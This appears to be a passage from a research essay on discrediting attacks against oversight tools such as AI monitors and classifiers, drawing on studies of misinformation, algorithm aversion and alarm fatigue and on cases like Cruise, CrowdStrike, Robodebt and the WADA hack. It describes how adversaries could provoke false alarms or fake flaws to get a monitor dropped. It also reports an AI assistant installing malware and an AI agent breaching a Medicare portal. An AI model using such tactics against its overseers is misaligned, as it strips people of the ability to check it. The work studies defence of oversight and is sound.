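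The damage was still measurable three days later. A fake fact-check that arrived three days after the video also worked, and lowered the video's credibility at least as much as an immediate one. Support for the climate plans, however, did not change significantly. (One oddity suggests caution about the smaller differences. Two groups that had so far seen exactly the same material also differed significantly in how credible they found the video.)

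In this experiment the attacker used the reputation of fact-checkers to discredit genuine evidence, just as a forger could put an AI watermark on a real photograph to make it look fake. Hameleers and Marquart told participants the truth at the end but did not measure whether they then trusted fact-checkers less, so the experiment does not show whether a forged verdict can discredit the checker as well as the evidence.

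These numbers may also not apply directly to AI oversight because the survey participants had less time and information. In three of the American surveys, the median participant finished in about four minutes, and had no way to investigate. The people responsible for a monitor have logs, colleagues and usually more time. They can also test the monitor on cases whose answers they already know, which would quickly expose a false claim that it misses half of all harmful actions. But they may have to justify their decision to people who give it as little time as the survey participants did.

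### Fact-checks

In their second experiment, Schiff and colleagues followed some of the false claims with a short statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation. The statement said that the politician disputed the story, but that fact-checkers had found evidence that the politician made the comments. According to the supporting material, the false claim alone raised support by 0.077 standard deviations compared with silence. With the fact-check added, support was 0.012 standard deviations lower than with silence.

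The researchers concluded that a fact-check can eliminate the liar's dividend. That may be right, but the dividend in this experiment was very small, and the gain of 0.077 (standard error 0.045) was not significant at the usual level. The experiment also included no reply to the fact-check. The researchers point out that in real disputes politicians do reply, and few people look for fact-checks. Fewer than 2 percent of participants clicked on the extra material about spotting fake news.

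An attacker who fakes a flaw supplies false evidence instead of denying true evidence. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested this with fake scandals about politicians in an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos about sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks by journalists reduced the damage.

Together with the American results, this suggests that video makes evidence more persuasive whether or not the video is genuine. False denials work poorly against real video, and adding a fake video makes a false accusation more effective. Someone who wanted to fake a flaw in a watermark detector might therefore do more harm with a doctored screen recording than with a written complaint.

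Correcting what people believe may not be enough to restore a reputation. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment on two populations, one American, in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos but did not repair their feelings about the politicians. This is less hopeful than Dan's result. However, the negative feelings had mostly faded by the end of the week. If attitudes to oversight tools recover at a similar speed, an institution could limit the damage by waiting more than a few days after an accusation before deciding a tool's future.

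### Warnings and facts about safeguards

A vote count is a tool for finding out what voters chose, and people who say an election was rigged are attacking that tool. Experiments on election fraud claims are therefore a better guide to attacks that discredit oversight tools than experiments on scandals are. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested ways to restore confidence in elections in the United States and Brazil, where defeated presidents had spread false claims of fraud.

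They compared two kinds of message:

- **Credible sources:** Participants read about people who had accepted the result against their own side's interest. In the United States, these were Republican judges and officials who confirmed Joe Biden's victory in 2020. In Brazil, they were mostly allies of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, including one of his sons.
- **Prebunking:** Participants read a warning that they might hear false claims, followed by facts about how officials protect elections, such as the testing and certification of voting systems.

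A control group read about unrelated subjects, such as hiking and cooking sauces. Everyone read an introduction and four short articles, had to stay on each page for at least ten seconds, and answered a question about it.

The first experiment involved 3,772 Americans shortly before the November 2022 midterm elections. The second involved 2,949 Brazilians in February 2023, about four months after their presidential election. For the third, in January 2023, the researchers recruited 2,030 of the same Americans again and gave some of them the facts about safeguards without the warning. The table shows the percentage of each group who gave the stated answer.

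| Experiment and answer | Control | Credible sources | Warning and facts | Facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2022: Biden was the rightful winner | 71.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 | – |
| The same, Republicans only | 32.5 | 43.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Brazil 2023: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6 | 64.2 | 63.4 | – |
| The same, warmest third towards Bolsonaro | 20.0 | 28.5 | 28.2 | – |
| US 2023: confident in the 2022 election | 86.8 | – | 87.1 | 86.8 |
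| US 2023: believed false statements about elections | 19.5 | – | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| The same, Republicans only | 41.3 | – | 24.4 | 19.7 |

Prebunking and messages from credible sources both worked, and often worked best on the people most inclined to believe in fraud. This is encouraging for defenders of oversight tools, because attackers have already reached these people. In Brazil, prebunking did better than credible sources on four of the six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud. In the United States, the two did about equally well.

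The third experiment tested the facts with and without the warning. The facts alone significantly improved five of the six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud, scored on a finer scale than the percentages in the table. With the warning added, none of the six improved significantly. The two versions differed significantly on only one measure, so the warning may not have done any harm overall, but there is no sign that it helped people's confidence.

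Among Republicans, the warning made the facts less effective at reducing belief in false statements. Carey and colleagues suggest that its reference to "politically-motivated groups" using misleading tactics may have made Republicans sceptical, since most of them regard fact-checkers as biased. An operator that announces that hostile critics are about to attack a monitor might irritate its critics in the same way. It seems more useful for the operator to explain how it tests the monitor and what happens when the monitor fails.

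A warning could still help moderators who face RedHerring texts, because they would learn something new and specific: that somebody is provoking false alarms in their queue. People learned much less from the warning about elections, because most of them had already heard years of argument about fraud.

In the last experiment, facts reduced belief in false statements by more than a third but hardly changed the share of people confident in the election. That share was already nearly 87 percent, so it had little room to rise. Still, an operator who measures only whether people know the facts about a tool could easily overestimate how much they trust it.

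Carey, Nyhan and colleagues report in *The Effect of Voter and Election Fraud Misperceptions on U.S. Election Legitimacy* that correcting specific claims of fraud failed to produce broader effects. An institution that rebuts each alleged flaw in an oversight tool separately may refute every claim and still not improve the tool's general reputation, while the attacker moves on to another claim. General facts about safeguards also apply to accusations nobody has made yet.

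### How long the effects last

Carey and colleagues questioned the first group of Americans again in December 2022 and January 2023, roughly one to three months after they had read the articles. The effects of credible sources were mostly too small to detect by then. Prebunking still reduced some beliefs about fraud, including how many seats in Congress people thought it had decided. However, none of the later effects differed measurably from the immediate ones, and only 54 percent of the original participants remained by January. The results suggest but don't establish that the effects of facts about safeguards last longer than those of endorsements.

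The researchers assumed that nearly everyone had already heard claims of fraud, and measured how well the messages repaired the damage. For ethical reasons, they never showed participants a false claim without a correction. The experiment did not test whether prebunking protects people against a new attack. For oversight tools, it would be more useful to know whether people who learn about a tool's safeguards in January will still defend it when a false accusation appears in June.

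The participants also had to read the messages, while the public can ignore them. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues used survey and behavioural data from around the 2020 and 2022 elections to study what Americans saw online. They found that few people had heavily one-sided information diets, but that reporting which questioned the fraud claims often failed to reach the public. A correction that works in an experiment may therefore achieve little if hardly anyone sees it. This problem should be smaller for a monitor inside a company, where perhaps only a dozen people decide its future and the operator can speak to all of them.

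### Admitting drawbacks openly

The accusations discussed so far have been false. When a tool has a real flaw, its operator has to decide whether to disclose it. Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on COVID-19 vaccines, which worked but had side effects and uncertainties that critics could exploit.

Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. They found that openness about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it but increased trust. The researchers argue this trust is worth having because authorities will need it when they ask people to be vaccinated again or in the next health crisis.

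For an oversight tool, these two effects could conflict. An operator who publishes a monitor's miss rate may earn a reputation for honesty but also lead the institution to drop the monitor. If the monitor is better than the alternatives, the operator should publish that comparison along with the miss rate, so that readers don't compare the monitor with a perfect one.

A British trial suggests that a message can be open about risks and uncertainties without becoming less credible. In April 2021, researchers took messages designed to persuade people to get vaccinated and rewrote them to give a balanced account of benefits, risks and uncertainties. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that readers found the balanced messages as trustworthy as the persuasive ones. Readers with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found them slightly more trustworthy. The trial measured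 how people rated the messages, which is a weaker test than whether they acted on them.

Poor disclosure may also damage trust beyond the product itself. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent said statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, about 91 percent blamed incomprehensible communication, and about 61 percent said important information was missing. However, people often misjudge what changed their minds, and the survey included only those who already had doubts.

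The case for disclosure becomes stronger if an adversary is likely to find the flaw anyway. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an institution has a 10 percent chance of dropping a tool if the operator discloses a flaw, and a 40 percent chance if a critic exposes it first. If nobody exposes it, the tool is safe. Let *q* be the probability that a critic will find and publish the flaw. Disclosure makes the institution less likely to drop the tool when

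0.40 × *q* > 0.10,

which means when *q* is above 25 percent. The calculation assumes that disclosure takes most of the force out of a later accusation and doesn't help attackers get past the tool. Neither vaccine experiment tested the first assumption, because they compared different official messages and did not have a critic reveal what the authorities had left out. The second depends on how much detail the operator publishes. An operator can report that a monitor misses one harmful action in ten without explaining how to be the one it misses.

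## How people react when an automated system fails

An oversight tool's future depends on how people react when they learn that it makes mistakes, whether its operator discloses a flaw or a critic exposes it. Psychologists have tested such reactions to automated systems mostly with forecasting programs and chatbots. Their results differ on how quickly people give up on a system. After several well-known failures, people's anger did not reliably predict whether they stopped using the system.

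### Seeing an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In three, participants played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real past applicants had done. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts, and chose whether it would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own.

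In four of the experiments, some participants watched the model make 10 or 15 practice forecasts and learned how each turned out before they chose. Others saw only the human's forecasts, some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

The model was better in every experiment. The human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error in the admissions task, and 90 to 97 percent more in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model beat the human, and even they chose the model less often than people who had never seen it work. (That last difference was significant in three of the four experiments that tested it.)

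The size of the effect varied considerably. In the first admissions experiment, the published test statistics imply a correlation of 0.38 between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model. In the two airline experiments, where the model's lead was largest, the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.15. A large enough lead might therefore protect a tool from rejection, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

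The table shows average confidence on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("a lot"). The "after" columns cover people who had seen only that forecaster's results.

| Experiment | Participants | Model, control group | Model, after | Human, control group | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, against oneself | 361 | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Airlines | 410 | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
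| Airlines (repeat) | 1,036 | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Admissions, against a stranger | 354 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable, because the control group knew only that thoughtful analysts had built the model and may have expected too much of it. But the participants' bets were unreasonable. People who had seen the model's forecasts were, on average, about equally confident in the model and the human, and most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human. A modest fall in trust was therefore enough to change the decision. Managers could drop an agent monitor in the same way if they came to see it as roughly as good as manual review rather than better.

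Participants also seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though the comparison is across separate experiments. If that holds in workplaces, moderators whose judgment a classifier replaces will be quicker to reject it than the managers who bought it will be.

Dietvorst has since offered a different explanation for the pattern. Chicago Booth describes experiments he ran with Soaham Bharti in which people seemed willing to take risks for exceptional accuracy. They cared more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about an equal difference between two bad forecasts, so they put up with an erratic human who is sometimes exactly right. On this account, people don't dislike algorithms as such, and they would be most likely to abandon a steady tool that is always a little wrong.

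*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting moderators adjust a classifier might save it from removal, but it would also let them easily weaken it. For instance, they might raise the threshold a little after each embarrassing false alarm, and a weakened classifier might be enough for an adversary.

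Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans over AI (−0.21 standard deviations). The effect depended strongly on context and often on how researchers had set up the comparison. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment, according to MIT Sloan's summary. Scanning a million log entries fits that description well, but deciding whether to suspend someone's account may not. Both reviews cover attitudes to AI in general, so they provide little evidence about how much a failure changes those attitudes.

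### Errors that nobody points out

People can only react to an error if they know about it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The assistant was right in the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth conversation, it argued for a wrong answer for every student, on a question the student had already answered correctly with great confidence.

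The researchers told half of the students the right answer after each conversation. An assistant that had been right until then talked 67 percent of these students into the wrong answer, compared with only 21 percent for one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had 420 participants, about half of whom got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Hints persuaded fewer people, but the pattern was the same.

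Jones and colleagues had expected students to start out wary and gain trust as the assistant proved itself. Instead, trust started high and fell only when students learned that the assistant had been wrong. (In another of their experiments, people followed an AI adviser 83 percent of the time and a human one 65 percent.)

The staff who run an oversight tool see its false alarms, because a reviewer opens each one and finds nothing wrong, but they usually don't find out when it misses a harmful action. In the earlier example of an agent monitor, reviewers would see 100 errors a day from the monitor that misses one harmful action and only 20 from the replacement that misses three, even though the original monitor is better for the institution. This gives an advantage to an adversary who provokes false alarms, because the victim's own reviewers confirm every error, while an adversary who relies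 on misses has to publish them with proof.

Even when people see the errors, they may react less than they should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

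The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who took the tool's success rate as the chance of winning would have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The average bid therefore fell by 6 cents, compared with 20 under that rule. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about their own skill may explain why even the highest bids were low.

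Anthis and colleagues expected people to punish errors on easy diagrams more than errors on hard ones, but the bids were almost the same (23 and 25 cents). The easy errors did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them, a small example of stated opinion falling without a matching fall in use. This suggests that a ridiculous error by a watermark detector might lead more people to mock it than to stop using it, at least among people who have seen its whole record.

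### Alarms that people stop answering

In a laboratory study, *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted people doing a demanding task with alarms, some of them false. About 90 percent of participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, so if only a quarter were true, they answered about a quarter. The rest tended to answer all the alarms or none.

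This habit is harmful because people who answer a quarter of the alarms without knowing which are real will miss about three-quarters of the real ones. An adversary who doubled the number of alarms by adding false ones would halve the number of real alarms answered, even if the staff had time to answer them all.

Hospital nurses show a milder effect. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital, where 87 percent of the alarms in intensive care and 99 percent on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Alarms are more frequent and nurses are slower during busy periods, so the alarms that required no action may not account for the whole delay.

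Air traffic controllers coped better with false alarms. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, from five American control centres. Nearly half of the warnings were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore real ones. Controllers can see both aircraft on the radar screen, so they can check a warning in seconds and often know about the danger before the alarm sounds.

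People seem to keep responding to alarms when they can easily check them, as the controllers and the volunteers in the intrusion-alarm experiment could. The students in the laboratory study had another task to do and less information for judging the alarms. These results don't fit a single threshold, such as Axelsson's assumption that people lose faith in a device once half its alarms are false.

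Responding to a system more slowly or less often is also different from abandoning it. None of the nurses or controllers could remove the equipment. If moderators begin to answer alarms late, a tool can lose much of its value long before anyone proposes to switch it off, and its owner may not notice.

### From one system to another

A failure can also make people expect errors from systems that had no part in it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on failures in government services. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person in one state had made serious errors, such as wrongly cutting a disabled woman's hours of care. They then estimated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make similar errors elsewhere. The table shows five of the experiments, with answers on a scale from 1 (unlikely to fail)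 to 7 (likely to fail).

| Service and participants | Number | Another algorithm | Another person | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, online sample | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, national sample | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud checks, technology workers | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, online sample | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
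| Consumer complaints, online sample | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are much alike. In the unemployment experiment, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7), and this difference accounted for most of the gap. Knowing more about AI made no difference, so technical staff may react the same way.

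The gap almost disappeared when participants read that the algorithms had been built by different contractors and had little in common. It also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. An operator could therefore respond to a scandal about someone else's tool by explaining how its own tool differs and who reviews the results.

These experiments compare reactions to a failed algorithm with reactions to a failed person. In the studies in the table, everyone who rated the second algorithm had first read about a failure, so the numbers don't show how far trust fell. Some generalising is also sensible, because if two states bought their software from the same company, a failure in one would be good evidence about the other.

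In three of the experiments, participants also said whether they would apply for the service if they needed it. They were less inclined to apply after an algorithm's failure than after a person's, by 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations. But stating an intention in a survey has no consequences, and someone who has lost a job has strong reasons to apply anyway.

One assistant's misconduct, like incompetence, affects how people judge similar assistants, according to *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025). Participants read about a human or AI office assistant that either deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for late work or followed normal procedure. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to do various wrong things.

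In the first experiment (720 people), the misdeed raised the rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases didn't differ significantly. In the second experiment (684 people), the assistant had a name and participants rated all AIs and all humans. One AI's misdeed raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while one human's misdeed left the rating of humans almost unchanged (4.05 and 4.15).

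The title's "double standard" therefore depends on the second experiment, and on comparing AIs with all of humanity. Few people would change their opinion of humanity because one human assistant was dishonest. And even after the misdeed, participants thought AIs less likely to do wrong than humans. Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgments and didn't ask whether anyone would stop using an AI. But their result suggests that when an agent's monitor is also an AI, a scandal about the agent could reduce trust in the monitor at the time the institution most needs it.

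Poor performance by one algorithm can also make people averse to unrelated algorithms, an effect that Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied in *One Bad Apple*.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people's beliefs about a single AI carry over from one task to the next. Their 240 participants used the AI to check grammar, plan a trip and answer questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30 percent for grammar, 60 percent for trip planning and 90 percent for the picture questions. Each task had ten rounds. After each round, participants saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

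People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 to 4 points higher. If an operator uses the same AI to summarise reports and to monitor agents, and bad summaries lower the staff's estimate of its accuracy by 30 points, they might start out trusting it about 10 points less as a monitor.

Someone who has just watched an AI fail at grammar has learned something about whoever built it, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. Part of the correlation also has a simpler explanation: some people are optimistic about AI whatever it is doing. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence that experience carries over. The AI's actual accuracy in one task predicted people's starting estimate in the next, but not after the researchers controlled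 for what people had come to believe.

Within each task, participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, so an error that should have lowered an estimate by 10 points lowered it by about 5. This caution is hard to reconcile with the idea that people abandon algorithms after a few mistakes. One possible explanation is that when people are nearly undecided about using a tool, a small change in belief can change their choice. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the participants who had seen the model's forecasts were nearly undecided, since on average they were about equally confident in the model and the human.

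### News of cyberattacks and trust in elections

News of a cyberattack on a power grid can also make people distrust a vote count. *Cyberattacks Shake Voters' Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party* (Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier, 2025) describes a survey of more than 3,000 American voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. The researchers showed participants realistic but fictional news reports. Some saw reports of cyberattacks on election systems, others of attacks on unrelated targets such as the power grid, and a control group saw neutral news.

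Reports of cyberattacks, even on unrelated infrastructure, reduced trust in the election among supporters of both parties. Shandler and colleagues suggest that people generalized from one digital system to another, much as Longoni and colleagues' participants did from Michigan's algorithm to Arkansas's. Belief in an accurate count fell nearly twice as much among people who had voted on a digital machine as among those who had voted by mail without using any technology.

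The essay gives few figures for judging the size of the effect. According to the essay, two-thirds of Democratic voters became more sceptical of the result, but their candidate had just lost, and losing voters usually trust a count less, so the reports can't account for all of that change. Machine voters may also differ from mail voters in ways that affect how they react to such news. The essay doesn't report how long the doubts lasted or whether they made anyone less likely to vote.

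The power grid result is the most worrying one for oversight tools. It suggests that the operator of a watermark detector could do everything right and still lose some public trust because somebody hacked a different company. An adversary could attack the weakest system in a field and rely on the news to reduce trust in the rest.

### Cruise

Real failures show how people react when they have something to lose. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

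Cruise kept its permits for three weeks, until California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended them on 24 October. The department said that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It also said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but two days after the suspension it stopped driverless service nationwide. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the business.

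Cruise's passengers could not show whether they still trusted the company, because the regulator and then the company itself took the cars off the road. Attitudes to driverless cars in general are a better test of public reaction. In the American Automobile Association's yearly survey, 68 percent of drivers said they were afraid of self-driving vehicles in early 2023, before the collision, compared with 66 percent in early 2024 and 61 percent in early 2025. If the collision made people more afraid of driverless cars in general, the effect was too small or too brief to appear in a yearly survey.

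Waymo, Cruise's main rival, which belongs to Google's parent company, was giving more than 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024, about twice as many as in May. The spillover that appears reliably in questionnaires did not stop people from riding in another company's cars, though Waymo might have grown even faster without Cruise's failure.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's Falcon is closer to an oversight tool, because it monitors customers' computers for signs of intrusion. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. In September, a CrowdStrike executive apologised to a committee of the US Congress.

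CrowdStrike kept nearly all its customers. It reported a gross retention rate of 97 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2024, less than half a percentage point below the previous quarter. This rate measures how much subscription revenue a company keeps from existing customers, not counting additional purchases. Investors reacted more strongly than customers. The share price fell by more than a third within about two weeks, but had recovered by late November.

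Retention is still an imperfect measure of trust, because customers can lose trust in a product and keep using it. Many CrowdStrike customers had multi-year contracts, and replacing security software on thousands of machines is slow and risky. CrowdStrike also offered customers extra products on generous terms after the outage, which probably kept some who might otherwise have left. Similarly, an attack on a well-established monitor may fail because the institution would rather keep a tool it distrusts than replace it. A newly installed tool would not have this protection.

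The type of failure may have helped too. The update crashed computers but didn't show that Falcon was bad at finding intruders. A customer who believed Falcon still caught attackers had good reason to keep it and demand better testing of updates. A published list of intrusions that Falcon had missed could have been more damaging, even if no flights had been delayed.

### Robodebt

The Australian government used an automated scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported every two weeks. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have cheated. The government wrongly demanded money from several hundred thousand people.

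By early 2017, people who had received these demands were protesting publicly and newspapers were reporting their stories. The government kept using income averaging until November 2019, when a legal challenge forced it to concede that debts calculated this way were unlawful. It later repaid the money, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt had a real and serious flaw that was public for almost three years before the institution dropped the tool. The people who distrusted it most couldn't leave, because they needed welfare payments, which only the government provided. The officials who could drop it had reasons to keep it, including the money it was expected to recover. Falls in use are therefore as poor a measure of trust here as they are for CrowdStrike, and public anger was an equally poor guide to what the institution would do. A discrediting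 attack has to reach the people who can switch the tool off, and their views may be very different from those of the people the tool affects.

### Waymo and Medicare in 2026

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had crashed, but it then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

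A week later, Waymo's cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Both the regulator and the company limited their response to the roads on which the cars had failed. Only a few weeks have passed, so it is too early to tell whether passengers will stop riding. An institution could respond in the same way if somebody shows that a misuse classifier can't handle Zulu, by no longer relying on the classifier for Zulu but keeping it for English.

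The other case of 2026 involved an OpenAI agent. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that in June the agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

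That is a strong reaction to a failure with minor effects, but it came from a politician, and politicians have to respond when a foreign company's software enters a government health system. The reaction doesn't show whether Australians used OpenAI's products or Medicare's online services any less, and the experience of Cruise's rival and of CrowdStrike is a reason to be cautious about assuming they did.

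### Did concealment do more damage than the failure?

In several of these cases, people learned of the failure late or from somebody else. For Cruise, there is a fair argument that the cover-up did more damage than the failure itself, because California let the company keep operating after the collision and suspended it after learning about the dragging. But California learned at the same time that the car had behaved much worse than the department had thought and that Cruise had not made this clear, and the department's order cited both.

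Cruise's motives are also less clear than the word "concealment" implies. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor internet connection and had failed to mention the dragging. The firm blamed bad judgment and hostility toward regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

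CrowdStrike's failure affected far more people than Cruise's, but the company admitted fault the same day, published a detailed explanation within three weeks, and kept nearly all its customers. The comparison favours openness, but the two companies also differed in many other ways. Cruise had injured someone and depended on a permit that one regulator could suspend overnight, whereas CrowdStrike depended on thousands of customers who would each have had to go to the trouble of leaving.

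Concealment and failure are even harder to separate in the case of Robodebt. The royal commission found that officials had legal advice in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful without new legislation, and that they later misled the ombudsman who was investigating it. Hiding this protected the scheme for a time and kept it running, so more people received false debts. The concealment probably made the final disgrace much worse, but some of that disgrace was for the extra harm from the delay.

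In the Medicare case, the direct effects were minor and the delay lasted about three months, so it is the most likely of the four cases to be an example of anger at late disclosure. But a company can disclose late without having concealed anything. If it takes two months to discover what its agent did, its fault is poor monitoring, which needs a different remedy from knowing at once and saying nothing.

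The cases suggest only that regulators severely punish an organisation when they think it has misled them, probably because they depend on its reports to do their work. There is no comparable evidence that customers or the public care more about the concealment than about the failure. The disclosure experiments on vaccines don't settle this either. A simple experiment could settle it by telling every participant about the same attack that a monitor missed, varying only whether the operator or a journalist revealed it, and asking a week later whether they would renew the contract.

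## Hostile campaigns against oversight bodies and elections

American prosecutors have accused foreign hackers of trying to destroy confidence in drug testing in sport and, in a separate case, in the counting of votes. By contrast, nobody caused the failures of Cruise, CrowdStrike or Robodebt in order to discredit them. The evidence of intent in the two hacking cases comes mainly from indictments, which are accusations that prosecutors would still have to prove at trial. The indictments are still useful because they list the alleged acts, often day by day, and in the sports case the victim had already confirmed parts of the story.

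### The anti-doping leak

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) coordinates drug testing across international sport. An athlete who needs a banned drug for a medical condition can apply for a therapeutic use exemption. Exemptions are confidential because they reveal athletes' illnesses, so the public has to trust the doctors who grant them.

On 18 July 2016, an investigator appointed by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reported that the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics. WADA recommended that the organisers of that summer's Olympics and Paralympics in Rio de Janeiro refuse all athletes entered by Russia. The Olympics barred 111 of them, and the Paralympics barred the whole team. *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2018), an indictment of seven officers of the GRU,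 Russia's military intelligence agency, alleges that computers began probing WADA's network for weaknesses the day the report came out.

In early August, the hackers sent eleven WADA employees an email that seemed to come from the agency's chief technology officer. About four of them clicked a link that stole their passwords. Two officers also flew to Rio to break into the Wi-Fi that anti-doping officials used. The group captured an Olympic official's password for WADA's database and was copying athletes' records by the end of the month.

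From 12 September, the hackers published the records on a website, pretending to be activists called the "Fancy Bears' Hack Team". They eventually released records of nearly 250 athletes from almost 30 countries. According to the indictment, one goal was to "undermine, retaliate against and otherwise delegitimize" the work of the organisations that had exposed Russian doping. Retaliation is revenge, but undermining and delegitimizing that work is very close to the definition of a discrediting attack.

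The campaign mixed true and false material. WADA confirmed that the intruders had accessed athletes' exemption histories, but prosecutors say many of the published WADA documents differed from the originals. The website claimed to have "proof of American athletes taking doping", but an exemption shows only that an athlete had permission to take a drug. Because the theft was real, WADA couldn't dismiss the leak as a forgery, and correcting the altered records in public would have revealed more about the athletes' health.

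To get attention, the hackers sent direct messages to about 116 reporters and exchanged emails with about 70. Their only condition was that reporters name the Hack Team in the story and send the hackers a link to it.

### How WADA answered, and what the leak exposed

WADA learned of the break-in on 13 September and that day shut down every database account created for the Rio Olympics. The International Paralympic Committee's *WADA updates on cyber security breach* (2016) carries the statement WADA issued three weeks later. The agency described how the intruders had got in and said outside investigators had finished more than 90 percent of their analysis without finding a wider breach. It warned that some of the published data did not match its own. It also notified the affected athletes and defended exemptions as a rigorous and necessary part of sport.

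WADA's president said the therapeutic use exemption (TUE) system worked perfectly, according to Cycling Weekly's *WADA president says TUE system 'works perfectly'*. He also called the hackers' presentation political, because they always chose leading Western athletes. He was probably right about the hackers, but his claim about the system was hard to defend.

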